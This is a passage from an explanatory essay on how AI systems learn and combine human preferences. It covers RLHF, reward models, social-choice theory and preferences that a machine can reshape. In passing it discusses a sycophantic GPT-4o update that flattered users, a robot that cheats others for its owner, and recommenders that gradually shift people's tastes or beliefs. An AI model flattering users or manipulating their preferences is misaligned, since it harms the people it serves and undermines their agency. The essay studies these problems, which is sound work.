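In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), including Russell, asked how much an observer can learn, without intervening, about the preferences of a person who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss shrinks to zero over time, it can learn which option is best and nothing else. For example, someone who watches a thriller every night may like only thrillers, or may like every kind of film equally. If no thrillers are left, an observer that has to pick a film can't tell whether the person would like another kind.

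The observer can do better if the person keeps making noisily rational choices while her estimates of her own tastes improve. It can then work out each option's value from how often she chooses it, using the same logarithm and division by β as in the tea example. Her lapses are useful because they show which options she likes second and third best. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely picks, and the method needs the correct β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that noisy rationality isn't a realistic model of limited minds. To follow the formula, a person would have to know the value of every option exactly and then choose with the right amount of randomness.

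### Learning from ratings

RLHF is the most widely used method to grow out of these ideas. Engineers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare or rate the model's answers to the same request. The engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments, typically using the noisy-rationality formula with β fixed at 1. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73 percent of the time, the reward model should score A about 1 point higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for departing too far from how it behaved before this step.

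RLHF keeps the core of the third principle, since nobody has to write down what makes an answer good and the information comes from human choices. But it uses a narrow slice of behavior. Russell's list includes commands, inaction and the things people build, while a typical rater is judging a piece of text shortly after reading it. The reward model also has no separate place for the rater's errors. If raters reliably prefer confident answers to correct ones, it learns that confidence is good. (How it should combine raters who disagree is a further problem.)

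RLHF keeps less of the second principle. The engineers begin without knowing the reward, but the reward model usually gives each answer a single score, and training then treats that score as the objective. At that stage the system fits the standard model, with a learned objective in place of a handwritten one. A single score doesn't represent the different things people might want, so it can't be used to calculate how useful a question would be, as Robbie did before calling Harriet about dinner. A language model may still ask what the user meant, but RLHF encourages this only to the extent that raters liked such questions. The model can also learn more about preferences when the company collects more ratings and trains it again, but that depends on the company noticing that something is wrong.

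On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a follow-up quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI still considered the buttons useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

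DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company's standard evaluations showed no problem and users in trials liked it. Those trials were a poor check on the training because both relied on much the same measure, whether people were pleased at the time.

A thumbs-up can be weak evidence that an answer helped. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of helpful answers and to 70 percent of answers that merely flatter them. A system trained to get thumbs-ups will learn to flatter. If Robbie were given both rates and assigned each kind of answer a probability of one half, a thumbs-up would lower the probability that its answer was helpful from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46. But Robbie couldn't learn those rates from button presses alone. It would need other evidence of which answers had helped,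 such as what users said or did a week later.

The episode wasn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI made the diagnosis itself, so it can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons. It does show that approval and preference can differ in a product with, by OpenAI's count, 500 million weekly users. Many of those users then complained, and their complaints, which were also behavior, turned out to be better evidence of what they wanted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. OpenAI was making what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, that people who reward flattery are mistaken about what they want.

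## Acting for many people whose preferences conflict

A company that trains a model on the judgments of millions of people needs a way to combine those judgments. Russell's first principle requires the machine to realize "human preferences" but gives no rule for cases where people prefer different things. Such cases are common. Russell points out that even recommending a medical treatment involves the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers. He calls the problem *social aggregation*.

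### A sum that counts everyone equally

Russell's working answer is for the machine to add up everyone's utilities, counting each person equally, and choose the action with the highest total. He replied to Gardels that such a sum already respects differences between groups. This is true for actions that affect only one group, because everyone else's utility is the same whatever the machine does and so doesn't affect the comparison.

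The argument is weaker than it looks, because preferences in Russell's sense cover complete futures, including other people's lives. If someone in one country strongly wants people in another to keep the Sabbath, what those people do on Saturdays affects how well the first person's preferences are met, and that preference is included in the sum with all the others.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejects the seemingly simpler option of giving each person a machine that serves only its owner. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the relevant passages in *Russell's Human Compatible*. If Harriet cares about nobody else, her robot, Robbie, might steal from online bank accounts for her. Holding her legally liable would only teach Robbie to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would cut in line at the checkout and find countless other legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense. People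 mostly leave such loopholes alone, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find them.

But nobody would buy a robot that spent its time helping strangers. Russell therefore allows Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for the robot, and suggests that society might compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others.

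Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could bring the cheating back. Suppose six people are waiting at a checkout and each customer takes a minute. If Robbie pushes in at the front for her, Harriet saves six minutes and the six others lose one minute each. With equal weights, this is a tie if we leave out the others' annoyance. If Robbie counts Harriet's minutes one and a half times, her gain counts as nine minutes against the others' six. Robbie will then stay in line only if the six people's annoyance is worth more than three minutes in total. A moderately loyal robot would therefore behave less well where nobody notices than where bad behavior upsets people.

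Hanson thinks the problem is smaller than Russell believes, because nearly everyone would have such a robot, and the robots would work together to spot and discourage violations. That should help with theft and line-cutting, but it would do less about legal loopholes and wouldn't protect people who have no robot or a much weaker one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Applied to a machine, it has three premises:

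- Each person's preferences among gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each person has a utility function.
- The machine's own ranking of gambles meets the same conditions.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the machine.

Harsanyi proved that the machine must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

apart from a constant that affects no decision. The third premise means that the machine's ranking can depend only on how much utility each person gets. The first two mean that a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes is worth the average of the two, both to each person and to the machine. A weighted sum is the only kind of formula that always turns averages for the people into an average for the machine. If the machine must also prefer whatever some people prefer and nobody opposes, all the weights are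 positive.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, reach a similar formula without assuming that the machine's own ranking meets the conditions. They require only that its policy be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another. If the machine can pick between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can give two people form a convex set. Each Pareto-optimal policy gives a pair on the outer edge of this set, and every pair on that edge maximizes some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. When the two people have the same beliefs, the machine can keep the same weights throughout.

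Neither result determines the weights. A machine that gave Harriet a weight of 0.999 and her neighbor Omar 0.001 would satisfy every premise. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by asking how someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of society. Such a person would maximize average utility, but would first have to compare being Harriet with being Omar. The sum also needs a list of people, which is hard to draw up when some of them don't exist yet. Harsanyi would have excluded malicious preferences from the sum.

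### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose Robbie has to choose between two options for Harriet and Omar:

| | Harriet | Omar | Total | Total if Omar's numbers are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Option Y | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Doubling Omar's utilities reverses the decision but changes nothing about Omar, who would still make exactly the same choices. "Count everyone equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utilities.

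This is a serious problem for the third principle, because Robbie could observe every choice Omar ever makes and still not know which column to use. Russell also counts groans, tears and pleading as behavior, and these seem to be some evidence of how strongly a person feels. But Robbie can use them only by assuming that a given amount of pleading reflects the same strength of feeling in Omar as in Harriet, which is another normative assumption like those Armstrong and Mindermann described.

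The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a *utility monster*, which always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose 100 people, one of them the monster, have 100 loaves of bread. Each loaf is worth 1 to an ordinary person and 2 to the monster, however many it has already eaten. Sharing equally gives a total of 99 + 2 = 101, while giving the monster every loaf gives 200.

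Unlike a utility monster, a real person gets far less from the hundredth loaf than from the first, which is why adding up utilities usually favors the hungry. The more practical worry is that Robbie couldn't recognize a monster, because doubling all of someone's utilities wouldn't change their behavior. If Robbie mistakenly put an ordinary person's utilities on too large a scale, that person would get too much, and their choices wouldn't reveal the error.

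One remedy is to set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. This stops the utility monster, and in the example it makes X and Y tie at 1 each. But the result then depends on which other options are on the list. Add an option Z that gives Harriet −10 and Omar 0. Harriet's scale then runs from −10 to 10, so Y counts as 0.7 for her, and Y beats X by 1.7 to 1. If Z instead gave Harriet 4 and Omar −20, X would count as 0.8 for Omar and would win by 1.8 to 1. Nobody wants Z in either case, but whoever adds it to the list determines whether X or Y wins.

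The 0-to-1 scale also ignores differences in need. If a hospital has one dose of morphine left, a patient in agony and a patient with a headache would each score 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it. Designers could instead set the scale by each person's best and worst possible lives, so that it didn't depend on which options were available. But then a person who intensely dreaded one remote outcome, such as damnation, would have very little influence over anything else.

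In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, assume instead that each person's utilities across all the options add up to 1. This favors people who like fewer options. Suppose Harriet enjoys only one of five films, while three friends enjoy the other four equally. Her film scores 1 and each of the others scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so all four people watch Harriet's film.

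Economists often measure the strength of a preference by what a person would pay. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) note that this measure is hard to connect with utility when people have unequal wealth. Someone with little money may offer $20 for something that matters enormously to them and be outbid by a richer person who barely wants it.

Amartya Sen, one of the writers Russell cites on this problem, argued that rough comparisons are often enough. Suppose one of Omar's units is worth k of Harriet's. In Harriet's units, Option X is worth 10 and Option Y is worth 4 + 5k, so Y is better whenever k is above 1.2. If Robbie is confident that k is between 1.5 and 4, it can choose Y without knowing k exactly.

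If k could be on either side of 1.2, Robbie might treat it as one more unknown and take an average, but his choice would then depend on whose units he used. If k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, its average is 1.25. In Harriet's units, X is then worth 10 and Y is worth 4 + 5 × 1.25 = 10.25, so Robbie should choose Y. In Omar's units, each of Harriet's units is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, which also averages 1.25. X is then worth 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 and Y is worth 4 × 1.25 + 5 = 10, so Robbie should choose X. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the designers still have to choose a scale even when Robbie is uncertain about k.

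### When people disagree about the facts

A fixed weighted sum has another problem when people's beliefs differ. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI and Russell's center at Berkeley, discovered it while thinking about who would share a machine. His examples in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) are a couple sharing a domestic robot and two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together.

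Suppose Harriet and Omar share Robbie and have to agree today on how it will spend tomorrow. A full day of Robbie's help is worth 30 to either of them, half a day is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Harriet thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, while Omar thinks it is 0.1. The weather doesn't affect how much either of them needs Robbie.

If they split the day, each gets 20. They could instead agree that Robbie will work for Harriet if it rains and for Omar if it stays dry. Harriet and Omar each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it to splitting the day.

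No machine with fixed weights can give both Harriet and Omar an expected value of at least 27. If Harriet's weight is r and Omar's is 1 − r, splitting the day is worth 20, working for Harriet is worth 30r, and working for Omar is worth 30(1 − r). Splitting is best when r is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3, Harriet gets the whole day in any weather, and below 1/3, Omar does. Critch and Russell, whose example uses the color of a cake instead of the weather, also check the ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

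Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general rule. A Pareto-optimal machine must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that the person gave to whatever the machine has since observed:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to the observations

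Suppose Harriet and Omar each start with a weight of 0.5. If it rains, hers becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling so that they add up to 1. Since 0.9 is above 2/3, Robbie works for Harriet all day. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but here the weights determine whose interests the machine serves. If Harriet and Omar keep making the same forecasts, a second rainy day raises her weight to about 0.988.

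A person only has to be less wrong than the others to come out ahead. Suppose it rains on six days out of ten. Harriet's daily forecast of a 0.9 chance of rain is badly overconfident, but Omar's forecast of 0.1 is worse. The odds between them change by a factor of 9 each day, in her favor on the six rainy days and in his on the four dry ones, so she ends up ahead by 9² = 81 to 1.

Desai and colleagues built such a machine for a small simulated frozen lake. One person wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five went astray. When moves always worked, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, because the second person had given such a run a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. On a slippery lake, the first move went astray. The first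 person had considered that impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

The review *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* summarizes Russell's proposal as adding up everyone's preferences while giving less weight to people whose beliefs match reality less well, which makes the result sound like a penalty for ignorance. In the theorem, the weights shift to settle a bet that both people wanted when they made it, and the shift depends only on their predictions about things the machine observes. Most people have made no such agreement, so it is unclear why a machine acting for everyone should treat them as if they had.

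The bet is also of doubtful benefit to the people who agree to it. Splitting the day produces 40 units of utility in total, while the bet produces 30 whether or not it rains. Harriet and Omar both expect to gain only because each thinks the other's forecast is wrong, and they can't both be right. The economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*. If Robbie used a single forecast for both of them, say a 0.5 chance of rain, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and Robbie would split the day. That seems the better choice, though it means overruling a plan that both of them prefer.

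Critch and Russell partly guard against this by assuming that each person knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change their mind any further. They call the assumption critical. If Harriet and Omar compared their reasons and both settled on 0.5, there would be no bet to make. Real negotiators often don't know what the other side believes, and may have reasons to hide their own beliefs.

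The loser also has a reason to back out. Desai and colleagues estimated what each person would expect from the robot at each step by simulating 100 continuations. The person who wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the robot turned, and then their prospects fell sharply. With a domestic robot, that might lead to an argument, but if a powerful AI system acted for two nations, one could try to seize or disable it just as the other gained control.

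### Reasons to exaggerate

In an assistance game with one human, Harriet has no reason to mislead Robbie, because they share the same payoff. When there are several humans, Robbie maximizes their total payoff, but each person wants to maximize their own. Both papers on *multi-principal assistance games*, in which one machine assists several people, examine how this conflict affects the evidence Robbie gets.

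Suppose Robbie sees that Harriet keeps her office at 20°C and Omar keeps his at 24, and sets their shared meeting room to the average, 22. If Omar realizes this, he can set his office to 28, which raises the average to the 24 he wants. If Harriet realizes it too, she can set hers to 12 and bring the meeting room back to 20.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that the same trick works on a widely used family of algorithms that learn by matching the average features of the behavior they observe. The best demonstration for one of N people is as close as possible to N times what they want minus the sum of what the others have shown. For Omar, this is 2 × 24 − 20 = 28. They also found an efficient way to calculate the best misleading demonstration in more complicated tasks, so designers can't count on cheating being too difficult.

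Whether a person has an incentive to mislead the robot depends on what the other people involved value. In a grid experiment by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, one simulated person valued two kinds of square almost equally. That person did best by behaving honestly when their partner valued one of the same kinds, but gained by misleading the robot when the partner valued only a third kind.

Changing the rule can't remove the problem in general. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, applies to any rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible outcomes. Such a rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. Allan Gibbard later extended this result to rules that use chance. The only ones that never reward misrepresentation are lotteries among simple rules, each of which either allows only two outcomes or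 lets one person's choice determine the outcome.

In some special cases, people can't gain by misreporting their preferences. If three people want 20, 22 and 24 degrees, Robbie can choose the middle value. Omar, who wants 24, gains nothing by asking for 28, because the middle value is still 22. This works when the options lie along a line and each person is less happy the further the result is from their favorite, but few real tasks are that simple. Charging each person for the loss their influence causes the others can also keep people honest, but then the machine has to handle money as well as preferences.

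The second paper proposes making dishonesty unpleasant. To pretend that he likes 28 degrees, Omar has to sit in his own office at that temperature. Suppose each degree away from 24 bothers him equally, and he spends β hours in his office for every hour in the meeting room. Raising his office by one degree adds β to his discomfort and brings the meeting room half a degree closer to 24, so lying benefits him only if β is below 0.5. If ten people share the room, lying benefits him only if β is below 0.1.

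Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call a situation *collegial* when people get enough of their reward from their own actions. They prove that everyone then does best to act honestly, whatever rule the machine uses to combine what it sees. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, it is enough for β, the weight people give their own choice relative to the group's, to be greater than M. Smaller values also help. When three people vote on three options and β is 1, the share of possible preferences that gives a voter a reason to vote dishonestly falls from a third to a ninth.

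For the machines that concern Russell, β would probably be very small. A week of uncomfortable pretending is a small sacrifice for influencing a system that will shape the rest of one's life. And β is practically zero when people teach a machine by rating or talking to it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters who knew that Tay learned from conversations got it to make racist remarks in less than a day by sending it many extreme messages.

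### What happens to disagreement in RLHF

RLHF usually combines many raters' judgments without anyone choosing a rule for doing so. Engineers pool the comparisons and fit one reward model, as if they all came from a single, somewhat erratic person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting method that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

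Borda count can favor an answer that most people like less. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, and the other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A. Each answer gets a point from each rater for every other answer it beats:

| | Points from the 60 percent | Points from the 40 percent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

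B wins, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. If the engineers had left out C, which everyone likes less than B, A would have won. As with option Z, a useless alternative changes the result. C might be a clumsier version of B, and a language model can easily produce hundreds of those. B's victory isn't necessarily bad, since B is the only answer that nobody ranks last. But it would be odd for the result to depend on how many weak variants the engineers happened to include.

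Borda count also loses much of the information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer A to B by 3 units, and 40 percent prefer B to A by 10 units. B is better on average, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units. Under the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, the first group chooses A about 95 percent of the time and the second group almost never does. Overall, about 57 percent of choices favor A, so the reward model scores A higher. The second group's choices can't show the full strength of its preference, because it already chooses B almost every time.

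Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so engineers can see where raters disagree or judge by different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A cautious system that used the low end of each range was less vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safety training.

Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how different voting rules behave. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Russell and ten other researchers argue that AI developers should use this work to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. One standard they discuss is that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change the outcome. Borda count fails this test in the example above.

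In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculate how much average utility different training methods can lose. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the noisy-rationality formula. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. For large β, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy.

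Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. With β = 20, the best method guarantees about a tenth of the possible average utility, while RLHF guarantees at most about a twentieth. Training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behavior. With that penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or even have no limit, depending on which answers people compare.

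These are worst cases, and real users may disagree in ways that do much less harm. The result also depends on putting everyone on the same 0-to-1 scale, with the drawbacks already described. Still, it shows that people's choices contain less information about whose preference is stronger when β is high. A high β means that people reliably choose what they prefer, which should make them easier to learn from, but it also means that someone with a mild preference and someone with a desperate one make the same choice nearly every time.

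### Fairness, rights and who decides

Even if the scales were settled and everyone reported honestly, many philosophers would object to maximizing the sum because it ignores how utility is distributed. In the first example, X has the higher total, 10 to 9, but leaves Omar with nothing. An *egalitarian* rule, which both multi-principal papers mention as an alternative, would maximize the utility of whoever is worst off. It would choose Y, where that person gets 4, over X, where they get 0. But the same rule would forbid reducing that 4 to 3.9 even if this gave someone else 1,000.

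The economist Peter Diamond raised a subtler objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose Robbie has one concert ticket, which Harriet and Omar want equally. The total is the same whether Robbie gives it to Harriet or Omar or tosses a coin, so Robbie has no reason to prefer the coin. Most people think the coin is fairer, but Harsanyi's second premise rules out preferring it, since a machine that maximizes expected utility can't prefer a gamble to both of its possible results.

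A utilitarian can answer that Omar would resent losing a coin toss less than being passed over, so tossing a coin has the better outcome once Robbie counts that resentment. This answer is convincing when Omar knows how Robbie decided. When he doesn't, there is no resentment to count, but giving Harriet the ticket every time still seems to treat him unfairly.

Rights are harder to fit into a sum of preferences. Russell told Gardels that the right to life trumps a religious belief that requires killing "every time", but no limit on the weight of each believer's preference can guarantee that result. If the victim loses a million units and each believer gains one, a million and one believers are enough to justify the killing. Lowering the limit only raises the number of believers needed.

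To get what Russell wants, the machine would have to rank the right to life above the sum, as the proposal by Benavoli and colleagues does with obedience to shutdown. This would bring the same difficulty, because a machine that ranked any reduction in the risk of death above everything else could never drive anyone to a concert. Harsanyi's solution was to judge general rules instead of single acts. Everyone would be afraid in a society that permitted such killings, so a rule against them produces more utility overall. This explains well why utilitarians would protect rights in most real societies. But the rule would protect a victim whose death could be kept secret only if the machine followed it even when breaking it would increase the sum.

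Trade-offs are unavoidable whoever decides, as Russell says, but people also care who makes them. Citizens accept laws they voted against partly because they had a vote, and they might reject the same laws if a company's machine had chosen them, even if its calculations were correct.

Russell could reply that the wish to have a say is itself a preference, so his sum already includes it. If people want self-government strongly enough, the machine will let them have it. But the machine would then have to estimate how much people value self-government and weigh it against everything else they want, and it might conclude that they would be better off with less. People also disagree about which rule should combine their preferences. A machine can't settle that by combining their preferences about rules, because it would first need a rule for combining those.

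Critch considers parties who can walk away from an agreement. If two nations can't agree on how a shared AI system should treat them, each will build its own, probably in a hurry, and the question of whose values the shared system should serve will no longer matter. Suppose one nation has a billion people and the other has ten million. Counting every person equally gives the smaller nation about 1 percent of the weight. If it could build a powerful system alone, it would have little reason to accept that share. The larger nation might have to offer it far more than 1 percent, and each citizen of the smaller nation would then count for more than a citizen of the larger one.

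## Preferences that change and that a machine can change

Even when Robbie acts for only one person, it has to combine conflicting preferences, because what a person wants changes over time. Russell calls this the *plasticity* of human preferences, meaning that experience changes them. He asks which human a machine should try to help, "H2022, H2035, or some time-averaged H", where the numbers are years.

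Russell also has a separate worry, that a machine might gradually mold Harriet's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Even if Robbie had no influence on Harriet, she would change as she got older, and Robbie would have to choose between her earlier and later wishes. A rule for making that choice wouldn't remove the worry, because the rule may give Robbie a reason to influence her later wishes.

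### Finding out and changing

Harriet can ask for something new without her preferences having changed. If she tries durian for the first time and loves it, Russell calls this a preference *update*, because she has learned something about a taste she already had. In a preference *change*, the taste itself becomes different. His extreme examples of causes are drugs and brain surgery. Robbie can follow an update because it is better information about the same Harriet, but after a change, the earlier and later Harriets disagree.

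A person who discovers what she likes can behave just like a person whose preferences have changed. Suppose Harriet refuses durian in March and orders it in June. If Robbie assumes that preferences never change, as in the original assistance game, it can only conclude that she has discovered what she liked all along. It would conclude this even if it had changed her taste itself, by slipping durian into her desserts throughout April and May until she got used to it.

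Under Russell's principles, machines serve the current preferences of current people, so they can adapt as moral standards change. He points out that nobody sensible would now want to adopt the preferences of second-century Romans, who had gladiators and slaves. But serving current preferences works less well for decisions with lasting effects. People often change their minds dramatically about end-of-life care after they become seriously ill, so Harriet may sign a refusal of treatment while healthy and then ask for that treatment when she is sick.

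A rule that always favored a person's earlier preferences would sometimes be wrong, and so would a rule that always favored the later ones. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens. They were right to follow that order, because the song had bewitched him by the time he pleaded. But many people would give the sick Harriet her treatment, which favors her later preferences.

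Russell's wide sense of "preference" helps a little. Harriet's preferences today cover her whole future, and she probably wants her older self to be free to change her mind. A machine that served today's Harriet would respect that wish. But a nineteen-year-old zealot might want the machine to hold him to his faith for life, and a machine that served him as he is today would have to respect that wish too.

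### Averaging over selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) defends a version of the time-averaged H. He wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favor staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favor adopting. Pettigrew proposes that people treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves. The value of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome give it, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected value, given their present beliefs.

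Suppose Harriet's present self rates adopting a child 4 and staying child-free 6. Her later self will rate adopting 9 if she adopts, and will agree with her present self if she doesn't. If her later self's ratings get weight w and her present self's get 1 − w, adopting is worth 4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w and staying child-free is worth 6, so she should adopt if w is above 0.4.

This is like Harsanyi's weighted sum applied within one life, and it also doesn't specify the weights or the scales. If the parent's 9 corresponds to a 6 on Harriet's present scale, no weight makes adopting the better choice.

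The rule is still reasonable for Harriet's own decisions, because it gives her future self some say without letting that self decide everything. It is more dangerous as a rule for Robbie, because Robbie can influence which later self comes to exist. If w is large enough, Robbie can increase the average by steering Harriet toward becoming easily pleased. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies the same formula to a machine's own changing goals. This use seems safer, because a machine that gives weight to the goals it would have after a correction has less reason to resist the correction.

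The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can assign numerical values to their possible futures. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as having a child, both teach people something they couldn't otherwise have known and change what they care about. She gives the example of choosing whether to become a vampire. Your vampire friends all recommend it, but you can't know what it is like until you become one, and becoming one would also change your values.

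Robbie might estimate the numbers better than Harriet, since it could have records of thousands of new parents. Paul would object that Harriet would then be living by other people's experience instead of her own. Paul suggests that people ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. Robbie could put that question to Harriet and leave the decision to her. This works when the choice comes at a definite moment, as with adoption, but a machine that changed Harriet a little every day might never have an obvious time to ask.

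Asking her afterwards whether she approves is no better. One popular test of a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to help people choose better, is whether people approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew takes up a concern that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about this test. If the nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, the person may approve only because the nudge has changed their values. For example, someone who has become a vampire may approve of having been bitten, but that doesn't show that the bite was in his interest.

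### Wanting only what you can get

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable as a model of *adaptive preferences*, which form when a person stops wanting something because she can't get it, usually without noticing. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately changing one's desires, such as by training oneself to enjoy simple food.

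Amartya Sen argued that adaptive preferences make people's desires a poor measure of how well they are doing. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had got used to their condition, not that they were healthier.

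A machine that adds up satisfied preferences could repeat the mistake. Suppose a ramp at the front door is worth 10 to a wheelchair user who expects to go out every day, and 1 to another who gave up going out years ago. If Robbie can build only one ramp, it will build one for the first user. In general, such a machine would give the least to people who have gone without for so long that they no longer want more.

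Robbie could discount preferences that exist only because someone lacked options. To identify them, it would have to work out whether the person would keep the preference if they had other options. Sometimes it could test this directly. If Harriet says she never wanted to study, Robbie can find an evening course she can afford and see whether she still doesn't want to study after a few classes. But the effects of long deprivation can outlast it, so her refusal wouldn't prove that she would have felt the same without it. And not all adaptation is bad. If a pianist loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching, Robbie shouldn't discount her love of teaching just because she would once have preferred performing.

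Martha Nussbaum relies less on what people say they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, that governments should secure for all citizens. Capabilities are opportunities, so nobody has to use them. A machine that followed her list would make sure the widows could see a doctor. But the omission objection would apply to it, because it would be working from a list of human goods. Designers could treat the list as a minimum and have the machine follow preferences above that. Somebody would still have to write the list, but this seems the best of these options.

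### Why a machine might change Harriet

Suppose Robbie chooses what Harriet watches every evening. She likes history documentaries, but good ones are hard to find, and Robbie's choices give her a utility of 5 an evening. Robbie could instead get her hooked on quiz shows, which never run out. An evening of quiz shows has a utility of 2 by her present tastes and 9 once her tastes have changed, which takes ten evenings.

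If Robbie judges by Harriet's tastes today, documentaries score higher, by 5 to 2. If it judges each evening by her tastes at the time, quiz shows are worth 2 an evening for the first ten evenings and 9 an evening after that. Over H evenings, quiz shows total 20 + 9(H − 10) and documentaries total 5H, so quiz shows score higher if Robbie plans at least 18 evenings ahead. By Pettigrew's average, an evening of quiz shows is worth 2 + 7w once the change is complete, which is more than an evening of documentaries if w is above 3/7.

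Robbie can choose the quiz shows without making a mistake about Harriet. She will really enjoy them and say so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) therefore argues that a definition of alignment as only satisfying the preferences people express can't distinguish machines that respect people's agency from machines that shape what people come to want.

### Eight objectives

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Russell co-authored, study this problem in a model where a machine's actions can change people. The model has states of the world, actions, and a set Θ of possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ covers a person's beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

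T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a leads from world s and cognitive state θ to world s′ and cognitive state θ′. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

Their main example is Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first assigns −100 to seeing conspiracy theories, but once he has seen them, he believes them and assigns +100 to seeing more. The first two exposures therefore add up to zero, and from the third onward the total is positive. The original Bob would want the machine never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the believer would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing.

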